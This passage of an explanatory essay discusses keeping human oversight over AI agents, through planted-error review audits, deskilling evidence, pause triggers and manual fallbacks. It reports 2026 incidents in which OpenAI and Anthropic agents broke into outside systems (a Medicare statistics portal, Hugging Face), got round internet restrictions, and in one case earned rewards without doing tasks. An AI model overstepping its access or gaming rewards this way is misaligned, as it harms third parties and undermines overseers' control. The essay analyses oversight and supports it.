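*(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.14 and *n* at 50, the range is about 7% to 26%.

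That range is wide, but narrow enough to act on. On the earlier illustrative figures, reviewing the agent's large claims was worth its cost only if reviewers caught more than about 17% of the errors, and was cheaper than giving the claims to a person only if they caught more than about 50%. Because 50% is far above the range, the retailer can tell that a person should decide the large claims, even though 17% is inside the range and it can't tell whether its reviews are worth their cost. Measuring the catch rate to within three percentage points would take about 510 planted errors and roughly £7,700 of reviewers' time, and would not change that decision.

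Planting too many errors at once can make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed a target far more often when it was rare. If the retailer has 1,200 large claims a month and the agent gets 6% wrong, the agent makes 72 real errors. Planting 50 more in one month would raise the error rate to nearly 10%, while planting ten a month for five months would keep it just below 7%.

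The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, and Ms Marsh can plant only errors she has thought of. She can check her result by asking a colleague to decide a random sample of approved claims again from scratch. Suppose reviewers stopped 10 real errors in a month, and the colleague finds 10 more in a sample of 200 approved claims. About 60 of the 1,190 approved claims are then likely to be wrong, so the reviewers caught about 10 of 70 errors, again 14%. If the second figure is much lower than the first, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.

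She should also count wrongful overrides. Reviewers should know that the retailer plants errors, but not which claims contain them. If their first low score leads to a disciplinary hearing, they will spend their time looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

### Whether people lose the skill

Reviewers may miss errors because they aren't paying attention or because they have lost the skill to recognise them. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

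In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed the 1,443 examinations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

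If the doctors' use of AI was the cause, a few months of it reduced their detection rate by about a fifth. But nobody assigned patients at random, and according to the review, the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the rate may have been changing anyway. The review found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

A larger study has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%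 of examinations before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse in the final period than at the start.

The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so they would have missed any decline in finding smaller ones. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The software also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they used it, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it. The Polish figure gives firms a reason to check for loss of skill, but it isn't a good estimate of how much to expect.

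In both studies the doctors went on examining patients themselves, while a refund clerk might go for years without settling an ordinary claim. The retailer can measure the effect on its own staff by giving each clerk thirty claims a month to settle without seeing the agent's answer. A clerk who used to get 4% of claims wrong would make about 14 errors in a year's 360 claims. If she makes 30, either she needs practice or the claims have changed.

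### The agent on the Medicare portal

AI companies, which have far more technical skill than a retailer, have also lost track of what their own agents were doing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

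The harm seems to have been small, but nobody closed the portal for nearly three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, using emails and messages a minister released to parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after going back through billions of old runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, another 29 days later.

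The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff there found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach as it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

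OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the weeks between discovery and notice validating and investigating the facts, but the portal stayed open for 34 days after the company knew. Kwon told the hearing that it would have been better to tell the agency even with only partial information. OpenAI has since said it will notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors training runs in real time, and that in October it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

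### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, says that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In the report, OpenAI concedes with hindsight that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

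Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Unnamed sources told iTnews that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face was safe and the FBI knew about it (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

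OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards, though it watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran. Separately, automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms.

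A firm that hears nothing from its suppliers and customers therefore can't conclude that its agent has stayed within bounds. Hugging Face's detection worked quickest in these cases, and most of the retailer's partners will have weaker security than an AI company. The retailer should search its own records of what the agent did outside the retailer's systems, and know whom to call at the courier and the payment company if it finds something.

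### Deciding in advance when to stop

The staff who let the June evaluation continue had to judge whether an alert was serious enough to justify an interruption. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a rule that reverses this. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

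This default makes sense because a short pause usually costs much less than an incident. Suppose an alert tells the retailer that refunds for one product have tripled. Suspending the agent for an hour delays about a dozen refunds, which might cost £10 in goodwill. If fraudsters would take £200 in that hour, the retailer should suspend the agent whenever the chance of fraud is above 5%. An employee who waits until fraud seems more likely than not will lose the retailer a good deal of money.

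Problems that develop slowly need a different trigger. The retailer could check a sample of 300 ordinary claims each month, which usually contains about nine errors, and suspend the agent if it finds 16 or more. With this rule, it would suspend the agent unnecessarily about once in four years. If the error rate doubled, the retailer would have a 72% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance of noticing within two. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more unnecessary suspensions.

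The catch rate can have a trigger too. If reviewers find 18 or fewer of 50 planted errors, the whole 95% interval for the catch rate lies below 50%, and large claims go back to staff. Ms Marsh should write these thresholds down while the agent is doing well, because later she may have a backlog to clear and a finance director who likes the savings.

Triggers can fail. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions, and the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This was much faster than in June or July, but far longer than 30 minutes. The retailer can find such faults without waiting for a real incident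 by raising a false alarm at three o'clock on a Sunday morning and timing how long the payments take to stop.

### Keeping a way to manage without the agent

Ms Marsh can use her power to suspend the agent only if somebody else can settle the claims. Suppose the agent handles 8,800 ordinary claims a month and a clerk needs nine minutes for each. Doing them by hand would take 1,320 hours, or nearly nine clerks working 150 hours a month. If the retailer has kept only three clerks who can do the work, they will settle 3,000 claims, and 5,800 customers will still be waiting at the end of the month. She would be under great pressure to switch the agent back on, even if nobody had repaired it.

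To avoid this without employing six spare clerks, the retailer could fall back on a fixed rule that automatically pays small claims on recently delivered goods, and leave the rest to its three clerks. If the rule covered two-thirds of ordinary claims, the clerks could just about manage the remainder. The rule would pay some false claims, and fraudsters would soon learn it, so it suits a suspension of weeks rather than months. The retailer should write and test the rule in advance, and run it on software that doesn't depend on the agent.

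The retailer should also rehearse working without the agent. If clerks settle every ordinary claim by hand for one day a quarter, they will handle about 290 claims at an extra £3.30 each, or about £1,000 for the day. The retailer can then check whether the clerks still have the right passwords, whether they know the current refund policy, and how many mistakes they make without help. A manual procedure written two years ago may look usable on paper even if it refers to a computer system that the retailer has since replaced.

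### Bringing an agent back in stages

When the agent is ready to return, the retailer should start it on the claims least affected by the failure. If the agent mishandled claims for missing parcels, it could resume handling claims for broken goods after a short test, while clerks continue to handle the missing parcels. Its earlier record on broken goods still counts, provided the repair to the agent didn't change how it handles those claims, but it must build a new record on missing parcels.

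OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed work in stages in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest such run restarted on 28 August under new safety requirements, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

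The incident of 20 September happened about three weeks after that restart. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, with internet access barred for frontier training. That same day, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved.

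Anthropic had stopped some of its work before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model because the model had started earning rewards without doing the tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and readmitted each flagged task only after someone had fixed and recertified it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it could return to its previous work. After the July incidents, it paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, but some were still awaiting human review.

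Conditions tied to each workload or team are better than a single date for everything, since a date arrives whether or not the repairs are complete. But the companies wrote their own conditions and mostly judged for themselves when they had met them. OpenAI's second pause suggests that its first set of conditions missed something important. The first pause may still have been useful, because the improved monitoring from August may be the reason staff learned of the September incident within hours.

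### Firms that brought people back

Companies outside the AI industry have usually taken work back for a different reason, namely poor customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents and had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, which had lowered quality. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

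Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer them. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business needs, and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

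Both companies kept their AI systems, despite reports that they had "abandoned AI", but both had overestimated how far they could do without people. Klarna's system went on handling most chats, with people available as well, and the bank's dispute was about how much work its system had removed.

Commonwealth Bank could recover quickly because it reversed its decision within weeks, while the people who knew the job were still there, whereas Klarna had to recruit. A firm that expects an agent to replace staff could deliberately keep them for a trial period, and count calls and complaints before making anyone redundant. At the bank, the first effective monitoring seems to have come from the union, whose members could see the queue of callers. Staff who are about to lose their jobs have an interest in finding fault with the replacement, but the firm can check what they say against its own figures.

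Klarna and the bank were also correcting a business decision, while the AI companies were containing a danger. A firm with poor customer service can leave the system running and bring people back gradually over months, but a firm whose agent is breaking into other people's computers has to stop it at once and work out the staffing afterwards.

### What makes withdrawal hard

Cost is one obstacle to restoring oversight, even for very rich companies. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. Information Age reports that OpenAI's search through old records for further incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day in October. A company that had monitored its agents from the start would also have paid for the monitoring, but it would have found the incidents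 while it could still limit them.

Lost skills are another obstacle. The studies of endoscopists don't establish how quickly people forget how to do a task, but a firm loses skills much more surely when the people leave. If the retailer has dismissed its clerks, it must hire and train new ones while claims pile up, and the colleagues who could have trained them may have gone too. Each round of redundancies therefore makes a suspension more expensive, a cost that was probably left out when the redundancies were justified.

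For the AI companies, competition may matter most. Suppose a pause would cost a company 10 but spare it expected losses of 20. The company should pause, unless a rival carries on and takes business worth another 15. Pausing then costs 25, so the company does better to continue. If both companies reason this way, both continue, although each would be better off if both paused. The losses a company counts also understate the harm to society, because some of that harm falls on others, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia.

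Anthropic therefore distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from a mechanism that would slow the whole industry, and it wants a mechanism that is lawful and verifiable. Condon reports that the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, while President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it wanted to keep its lead over China. Rivalry between countries poses the same problem as rivalry between companies, but countries have no government above them to enforce an agreement.

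Competition didn't stop either company from pausing in 2026, however, and OpenAI also gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Their pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of their work, so we can't infer much from them about whether a company would accept a year's delay.

Competition gives the retailer little excuse not to suspend the agent. Having clerks handle all ordinary claims for a month would cost about £29,000 more, and slow refunds might drive away some customers. But a rival would gain little lasting advantage in that month. A manager who says that competition rules out a suspension should have to explain what the rival would gain from it.
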